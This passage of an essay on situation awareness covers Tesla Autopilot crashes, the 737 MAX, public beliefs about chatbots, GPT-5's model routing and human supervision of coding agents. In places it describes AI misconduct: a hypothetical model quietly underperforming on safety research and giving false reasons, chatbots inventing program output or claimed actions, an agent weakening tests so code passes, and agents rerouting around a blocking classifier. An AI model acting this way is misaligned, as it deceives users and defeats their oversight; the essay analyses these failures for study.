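The last column is an interpretation, since NHTSA did not interview the drivers about their beliefs. The evidence for inattention is strong in the frontal crashes. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports how long the hazard was visible in 109 of them. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 crashes, and for more than ten seconds in 19 of those. A car travelling at 110 kilometres per hour covers about 150 metres in five seconds. In 82% of the 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all. These drivers had passed Tesla's attention checks.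 Their behaviour is what the automation conundrum predicts for a system that usually works without intervention.

A wrong belief about how Autopilot works may have mattered more in crashes where the driver had cancelled Autosteer. If a driver turned the wheel hard enough, Autosteer switched off but cruise control stayed on, so the car kept its speed while nobody steered. A driver who thinks of Autopilot as a single system that is either on or off underestimates its complexity, and may take the steady speed as a sign that it is still on. Drivers may also have known how this worked but not noticed that they had cancelled Autosteer, perhaps by resting a hand on the wheel. They had very little time to notice, because in 43 of the 55 such crashes that NHTSA examined in detail, the car crashed less than five seconds after the driver's steering cancelled Autosteer.

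The design also contributed. Autopilot resisted drivers who tried to adjust the steering, then switched Autosteer off. Competing systems that NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed automatically, so a small correction did not leave the car in a different mode.

NHTSA also objected to the name "Autopilot" because it suggests that the driver is not in control and may lead drivers to trust the system too much. This effect is plausible, but the crash data do not show whether it occurs. Even clear evidence of overtrust would not show whether drivers thought the system was simpler or more complex than it was.

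In December 2023, Tesla recalled the cars for a software update with stronger warnings and changes to reduce mode confusion. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars (98.8%) had the update by January 2026. These figures do not measure whether drivers pay more attention or understand the modes better.

In April 2024, on the day it closed the investigation, NHTSA opened a query into whether the update worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes of cars that already had the update, and notes that owners had to opt in to part of it and could easily reverse that choice. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) quotes the agency's finding that, in tests with the camera obscured, it could not identify any difference in when the warnings began before and after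 the update.

NHTSA is separately investigating Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable system, which also requires supervision. NHTSA (2026) moved this investigation to a more advanced stage in March, after reviewing crashes in glare, dust and other conditions that impair the cameras. The software either did not detect the poor visibility or did not warn the driver until just before the crash. According to E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla's 'full self-driving' mode*, the expanded investigation covers more than three million cars. NHTSA had by then identified nine incidents, in which one person died. Tesla has updated the software that detects poor visibility, but NHTSA reports that, by Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected only three of the nine incidents.

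These crashes differ from those in which the driver cancelled Autosteer. A driver may know that glare affects cameras and still have no way of telling that the cameras have stopped detecting the car ahead. The missing information is at level 1 of situation awareness. Knowing about glare would help only if it made the driver watch the road more closely whenever the sun was low.

### How often the same ignorance did no harm

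On the day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew, who had not heard of MCAS either, flew the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor. When the nose kept dropping, the captain switched off the stabiliser's motor, and the crew continued to Jakarta and landed safely. Investigators know about this flight only because the next one crashed. Before October 2018, other MAX crews had flown for more than a year without knowing about MCAS, and most never had a sensor fault that would have made it matter.

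Accident reports leave out nearly all cases in which a user held a false belief but had no accident, so they cannot show how much such a belief raises the risk of an accident. Suppose investigators interviewed drivers who had crashed after cancelling Autosteer and found that 80% had believed cruise control would switch off too. If a survey found that 80% of drivers who had never crashed believed the same, the belief would be equally common in both groups. It might still be one of the causes, because it might do harm only when a driver also looks away. But the crash reports alone could not show whether correcting it would prevent any crashes.

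In the simulator study, 16 of the 20 pilots left out the same step when describing how to abandon a takeoff at low speed. If an aircraft ran off a runway after such an attempt, investigators might find that the pilot did not know this step and call that the cause, although most other pilots apparently did not know it either.

Even the number of crashes is uncertain. NHTSA notes that Tesla mostly receives automatic crash data only when airbags or similar devices deploy, and that airbags deploy in 18% of crashes reported to the police. Tesla therefore probably does not learn of many less severe crashes. Public records can also lack the detail needed to show what drivers knew. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes further deaths in crashes where one of Tesla's two systems was reportedly on, but federal officials had redacted the records.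 Even if a system was on, it may not have caused the crash, and the driver may not have misunderstood it.

The causes investigators identify also depend on when they stop looking. *Perspectives on Human Error* observes that they often stop at the people closest to the accident. An investigator who stops there might blame the pilots' ignorance of MCAS, while one who continues will ask who left it out of the manual. Both explanations can be accurate, but the first suggests more training and the second suggests changing the manufacturer's decisions.

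### A hypothetical language model that does less on safety research

A developer can avoid some of these problems by giving an AI the same work under different conditions. Suppose a language model completed 16% of coding tasks when the instructions described the work as research on making AI more capable, but only 10% of matched tasks when they described it as safety research, and never disclosed that it was doing worse work.

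How much of the work the model completed would then depend on the purpose of the users' project. Users would know that purpose, but nothing would show them that it affected the model's behaviour. If they expected the model to work equally well under both descriptions, they would be underestimating its complexity.

Users would rarely learn from experience that the description affects the model's success rate. The model would fail 84% of the tasks even under the better description, so any single failure would look like the result of a hard task. Even if the tasks were otherwise comparable, a user would need roughly 490 under each description to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 10% and 16%. A user might also have correctly learned that the description made no difference with an older model, and wrongly assume the same of the newer one.

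Paying closer attention would help little, because no single answer would reveal the gap. The display would also be worse than the cockpit's, because the 737-300's instruments showed the current mode, though in a place that was easy to overlook, whereas nothing on this user's screen would show the condition. If the model also gave false reasons for its lack of progress, users who believed them would be trusting it too much, and could find this out only by redoing some of the work.

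An open refusal would be better for these users' awareness. They would lose the model's help, but they would know what the model was doing and could rewrite the request or use another tool.

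## Surveys and usage records from chatbots and AI agents

Surveys and usage records cover ordinary people's everyday use of chatbots and AI agents, whereas accident reports cover the rare occasions when a false belief about a system did serious harm. Surveys show what people believe about how a system works, which is one sense of perceived complexity, and usage records show what people do. Neither measures what users know about a system while it is running, so both provide only indirect evidence about situation awareness.

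### The parts behind one message box

A chatbot looks very simple, with a box to type in and a column of replies. OpenAI's ChatGPT has looked much like this since 2022, but the system now includes several models, instructions that users don't see, web search and other tools, and a memory of earlier chats, so its objective complexity has grown far more than its apparent complexity.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, a help page from late 2026, explains which model answers under each menu label. A paying user who selects GPT-6 also picks a thinking level, which is roughly how much work the model does before answering. GPT-6 Sol handles the four levels from Instant to Extra High, but GPT-6 Astra handles the top level, Pro. "Latest" means GPT-6.2 in the newer menu and GPT-6 in the older one. Free users can select Think for harder questions, but GPT-5.6 Luna answers either way.

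The model can also change without the user choosing a new one. When subscribers to the $200 plan use up their weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro, ChatGPT automatically switches them to GPT-5.6 Thinking at the Medium level. For workspaces with GPT-5.5, OpenAI describes a setting that lets administrators send the Auto option's harder questions to a smaller model. An employee who selects Auto could easily be unaware that this setting is on.

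ChatGPT's memory used to be easier to inspect. The first version, from April 2024, kept a list of saved memories that users could read. In April 2025, OpenAI let the model also draw on past chats outside that list, so users who thought the list was the whole memory now underestimated the system's complexity. Deleting something also became harder. OpenAI tells users to remove it from the saved memories, the memory summary, regular and archived chats, stored files and connected apps. According to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's improved memory makes it feel way more personal*, a January 2026 update made some of this more visible by listing any past chat used for an answer as a source.

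| Part of the system | What it can change | What the user can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Model selection | How well the system handles hard questions | A menu label, which may cover more than one model |
| Hidden instructions | Tone, rules and refusals | Only their effects |
| Search and other tools | Whether an answer uses current information or a real calculation | Links, or a note that a tool ran, if the interface displays them |
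| Memory | Which facts about the user affect the answer | Saved memories, and past chats listed as sources |
| Other models and agents | Which system did each part of the work | Varies by product |

The developer supplies the hidden instructions, known as a system prompt, that precede the user's message. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* that system prompts, tools and memory can change between sessions, sometimes without users knowing. The last row of the table is also becoming more important. OpenAI says that since September 2026 ChatGPT Voice has been able to use a second model, such as GPT-6 Astra, for searches and harder questions. Some coding products run several agents for hours.

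By Heymann and Degani's test, users need to know about a hidden difference only if their task depends on it. Someone who wants a synonym doesn't need to know about any of the parts in the table, but someone asking about this week's train strike needs to know whether the chatbot searched the web.

### What people think happens when a chatbot answers

In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, and Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 American adults about AI. They weighted the sample to represent the country, with a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points, and published the data. *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) reanalysed the answers about how chatbots work.

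Nearly everyone (86%) knew that chatbots write text and answer questions with it. Far fewer knew what a chatbot does when it responds to a prompt:

| Answer chosen | Share | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
| It is "guessing what words should come next based on patterns it learned" | 28% | None (the survey's correct answer) |
| It is "looking up the exact answer in a database" | 45% | Underestimated complexity |
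| It follows a script of prewritten responses | 21% | Underestimated complexity |
| A human in the background writes each answer | 6% | Hard to classify, since it replaces the machine with a person |

About two-thirds of Americans therefore chose an answer that describes the system as simpler than it is. Beliefs about how AI learns to write followed a similar pattern. Only 39% chose the correct answer, that it read huge amounts of text, while 33% thought programmers wrote rules for it and 23% thought people typed in answers to millions of questions.

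Using chatbots doesn't seem to correct these beliefs. Among regular users, 27% chose the correct answer about what happens after a prompt and 44% chose the database, almost the same as in the whole sample. This is not very surprising, because people would expect sensible answers to most everyday questions under either belief. But when someone asks about an obscure person, a database would return either the right entry or nothing, while a language model may produce a plausible biography of someone who never existed. A user who believes the chatbot uses a database has no reason to expect this, which is a failure of projection (level 3).

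Mishra suspects that believing chatbots retrieve answers from a database makes people trust them too much. This is plausible, but Mishra's analysis does not test it. The survey's correct answer also describes current chatbots less completely than it described early ones. An assistant that searches the web, reads several pages and then writes a reply does look things up, even though it doesn't retrieve an exact answer from a database. Some of the 45% may have been thinking of this kind of search. A person who picks "guessing what words should come next" may still imagine something much simpler than a large neural network.

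The survey also asked about hallucinations, meaning false statements that an AI makes up. Mishra reports that 51% understood the term, while 21% thought the AI "creates images in its mind" and 18% thought too many questions had overwhelmed it. People who chose the first wrong answer seem to have overestimated the AI's complexity, but they may just have been guessing at an unfamiliar word, since someone could know that chatbots get things wrong without knowing the term for it. Non-users did slightly better than users (52% against 49%), but the gap is well within the margin of error.

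People's explanations of a chatbot's odd behaviour are better evidence of overestimation. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) cites work by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro on nonsensical answers. People with a background in computer science, or long experience of language models, treated such an answer as an error and carried on. Novices thought the model had decided to give it, which they found uncanny and frightening. Both groups noticed the nonsense, but the novices attributed it to a more elaborate process, so their mistake was in comprehension (level 2).

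Everyday language is weaker evidence of what people believe about chatbots. Many people interviewed in the US and India for *Where Information Comes From*, a study by the news and technology research centre CNTI, said that chatbots "think", "know" or "understand". The researchers attributed this partly to the lack of better words. People also say that a phone thinks it is in another time zone, without believing that phones have thoughts.

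### Asking a chatbot for abilities it lacks

Conversation records can show people acting on a belief rather than reporting it. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) examines chats from April 2023 to May 2024 with a free chatbot that ran on GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. The chatbot's code was public, so the researchers knew it could not search the web, run programs or remember earlier chats.

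O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to screen 11,429 conversations about the programming language Python, then checked the likely cases by hand. In 450 conversations, or about 4%, the user asked for something that required an ability the system lacked. The most common was internet access (221 conversations), followed by exact calculation (85), running code (84) and producing images or other non-text output (62). These users appear to have overestimated the system's complexity, since they treated a language model without tools as if it had a browser and a calculator. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that some may only have been testing it.

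The chatbot often failed to correct them. It explicitly stated a limitation in about 25% of the conversations about internet access and 36% of those about running code. These counts come from searching for set phrases, so they exclude subtler corrections. In other conversations, it invented a result. One user supplied eleven numbers and asked which of them added up to 389. The chatbot wrote a program and displayed its supposed output, two sets of numbers with the right total, but one set included a 6 and the other a 14, neither of which the user had supplied.

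A user who believes such an output makes a level 1 error in situation awareness, because no program ran. Reading the reply more carefully might expose the bad arithmetic but would not show whether the chatbot had a tool for running programs. The same request would often be reasonable today, since many assistants do run code. OpenAI first offered this feature to some ChatGPT subscribers in 2023, so a person who knew that ChatGPT could run code could have wrongly assumed the same of another chatbot with a nearly identical message box.

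### GPT-5's automatic model selection

Before OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT defaulted to GPT-4o, a fast model, and users who wanted slower, more careful reasoning picked another model from a long menu. GPT-5 hid this choice by using a router, software that sent each question to one of several models, including a main model, a "thinking" model and smaller versions of both (Fortune, 2025). TidBITS (2025) expected many people to benefit because they had never tried anything but GPT-4o, and noted that paying users could still select GPT-5 Thinking by hand.

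Many users thought GPT-5 was worse than OpenAI had led them to expect. In one test described by The Edge Singapore, GPT-5 gave three as the number of *b*s in "blueberry". After an instruction to "think harder", it gave the right answer, apparently because the router then chose a reasoning model. A single test can't establish that the router was the cause, since any model might correct its answer after a hint that the first one was wrong.

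The day after GPT-5 launched, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the router, which chooses between several models, had been broken for part of the previous day, and that GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" as a result (quoted in Willison, 2025). If he was right, people who blamed the new model for weak answers had underestimated the system's complexity, because they thought GPT-5 was a single model. But Altman's explanation was convenient for OpenAI, and some people complained because they missed GPT-4o. No survey appears to have separated these complaints from those caused by the router.

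This was close to mode confusion, but users could do little about it. A pilot can read the name of the active mode, whereas ChatGPT users saw the name GPT-5 whichever model answered. Even a user who fully understood the router could not have known that it had failed. The missing information also mattered to the task, unlike the back-end switch in the invented coding agent, because the choice of model affected the quality of the answer.

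Altman promised to show more clearly which model was answering, to make it easier to request more thinking, and to let paying users keep GPT-4o. The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* reports the controls that followed. The outlet commented that complexity "can't be eliminated, only shifted", since users now had to do some of the router's work. The Decoder also covered a 2026 redesign that offered Instant, Thinking and Pro in the main menu and moved the automatic option to a page called "Configure".

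The new controls show users roughly what they have requested. However, according to the current help page, the same label can still cover different models, and usage limits can still cause a switch to another model. None of these reports measured whether users understood the system better afterwards.

### Records of people supervising coding agents

An AI agent takes many actions for each request, so its user has to decide how closely to watch. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people do this with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. At the time of the study, Claude Code asked for approval before each action by default, but users could turn on automatic approval. They could also interrupt the agent while it worked.

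| Measure | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns in which the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it finishes, it asks a question, or the user interrupts it. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

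Anthropic interprets the rise in interruptions as a sign that people shift to active monitoring as they gain experience. In its view, beginners check each action beforehand and so have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Other explanations it lists are that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings pushed beginners towards approving each action.

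Turn length could also affect how often users interrupt. Suppose a user has a 5% chance of interrupting in any given minute. The chance of an interruption is 5% in a one-minute turn but 1 − 0.95², or nearly 10%, in a two-minute turn. If experienced users give the agent longer jobs, their interruption rate per turn could double without any increase in vigilance. People who found the agent hard to supervise may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session, which would make the experienced group look more skilled.

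Interruptions also don't always show awareness of the AI. When Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for them, the most common was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), which requires some understanding of what the agent is doing. Another 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and a user can notice slowness without that understanding.

Automatic approval is just as ambiguous. Two programmers who each let an agent run for an hour without interrupting would leave identical records for that hour, even if one knew which files it would change, had limited its permissions and planned to test the result, while the other had forgotten what it was doing. Distinguishing informed delegation from lost awareness would require asking both of them, halfway through, what the agent was doing and what it would do next, as SAGAT does in a simulator.

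Human supervision also seems to decrease as tasks get harder. Humans had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks taken through Anthropic's programming interface, which other companies use to build agents, compared with 67% on complex ones. These figures compare levels of task complexity, not system complexity. The agent makes up for some of the difference. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupt it.

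### What users catch when they approve each action

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, which casts doubt on whether requiring approval for every action is safer. The approval rate alone is weak evidence about users' attention, however, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the commands were harmless.

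In a controlled experiment, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The command was on the screen, so approving it suggests a failure of perception or comprehension, and the decline over a session is consistent with research on vigilance. But the testers had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, so some may have seen the command and not cared. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it used to support replacing most prompts with an automated check.

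In auto mode, a classifier reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026. The classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, a large improvement in safety. Auto mode also removes many prompts that few people seem to have read, but it adds another part that users have to understand to stay aware of what the system is doing. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to asking for approval. The system changes modes by itself, much as the 737's automation does, and a programmer who left it running overnight could find it stopped at an approval prompt the next morning.

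Permission settings can be confusing in other ways. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which control the computer directly. Auto mode suspends users' broadest approval rules and restores them when the user leaves that mode. Anthropic doesn't report how many users know which rules are in force at a given moment.

Cursor, a competing coding product, has a similar check. Its classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and sends the reason back to the agent, which can often find another way. Only about 7% of chats in this mode lead to an interruption. In a session without interruptions, the agent may have done nothing risky, or it may have tried something risky that the classifier blocked. Users who can't tell which happened may think too highly of the agent.

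### Predicting an agent whose plans can change

Projection may be the hardest level of awareness to maintain with agents. In *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming*, Lou, Lu and colleagues (2025) approached the problem through team situation awareness, the idea that teammates coordinate well when they share an understanding of the task and can anticipate one another. They proposed treating AI agents as team members, with clear but flexible roles and continuous feedback to keep everyone's awareness up to date.

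Their 2026 paper is much less confident about feedback. In it, Lou and colleagues argue that updating works when the thing people are trying to understand stays reasonably stable, and that agents are open-ended in three respects:

- An agent chooses and revises its steps as it goes, so nobody can fully specify its course of action in advance.
- It produces fluent explanations and plans whose basis is hard to check.
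- The model, instructions, tools and memory that govern it may change from one session to the next.

Of these, changes to the agent harm users' projection the most. A user who has watched an agent fix fifty bugs has learned how one configuration behaves. If an update gives the agent new tools or priorities, that experience leads the user to confidently mispredict how it will handle the next bug. Lou and colleagues suggest that repeated interaction may even worsen a misunderstanding rather than correct it, for instance when early outputs anchor a user's picture of the task and later ones seem to confirm it.

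One proposed measure is "projection congruence", or how far the human and the AI expect similar futures and give similar weight to competing goals. Suppose a user thinks there is an 80% chance that a coding agent will fix a faulty function and a 20% chance that it will change the test that exposed the fault, while the agent's forecast is 50% for each. Adding the smaller figure for each outcome gives an overlap of 50% + 20%, or 70%. This overlap is only one possible way to measure congruence, and a high score would not prove either forecast right, because the agent might do something that neither forecast included.

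The argument is theoretical and probably overstates how much users need to predict. A manager rarely knows which document an employee will open next, but can still expect a report by Friday. A programmer may not know how an agent will fix a bug, but can still know that it cannot publish the code without permission. Such fixed limits make an open-ended agent predictable where it matters most, if they hold and the user knows them. Lou and colleagues' argument is stronger for harms that occur within the limits, such as an agent weakening a test without telling the user so that the code passes.

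### Plan previews, activity views and summaries

Products for supervising agents commonly offer three kinds of display. A plan preview lists the agent's planned actions before it starts, which mainly supports projection. An activity view shows actions as they happen, which mainly supports perception. A summary describes the work afterwards and can help with comprehension, but it usually comes too late for the user to intervene.

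Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users scrutinize plans more closely. That may be right, but the difference could also arise because each plan contains many decisions. If a user had an independent 3% chance of objecting to each step, they would object to at least one step in a 16-step plan about 39% of the time (1 − 0.97¹⁶). A better test would insert a dangerous step into some plans, as Anthropic did with the permission prompts, and count how many users caught it.

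Even so, it is probably better to ask users to approve a plan than to approve a fiftieth command in a row. A plan shows them how the steps fit together and lets them object before any harm is done. Claude Code often does something similar unprompted, since 35% of its stops are to offer a choice between approaches. The pilots in Vogl and colleagues' study understood their automation better when they decided what it should take over, and choosing an approach might likewise help programmers understand what their agent is doing. But a plan goes out of date when the agent hits an obstacle and changes its approach. A user who remembers the approved plan would then have a detailed but mistaken picture of the agent's work, so a plan preview needs an activity view that marks departures from the plan.

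An activity view has to be selective, because an agent can take hundreds of actions in an hour. It should also come from the surrounding software, like the log in Hildebrandt's design, and not from the model's own account. O'Brien and colleagues' chatbot told one user that it had tested its code on another website, although it could not run code or reach a website. They also quote a technical report's finding that OpenAI's o3 model frequently made up actions it claimed to have taken, then defended them when users objected. Reasoning text has a related problem, because readers mostly can't tell which steps led to which. A summary containing "all tests passed" should therefore link to the software's record of the test run, so the user can check whether it took place.
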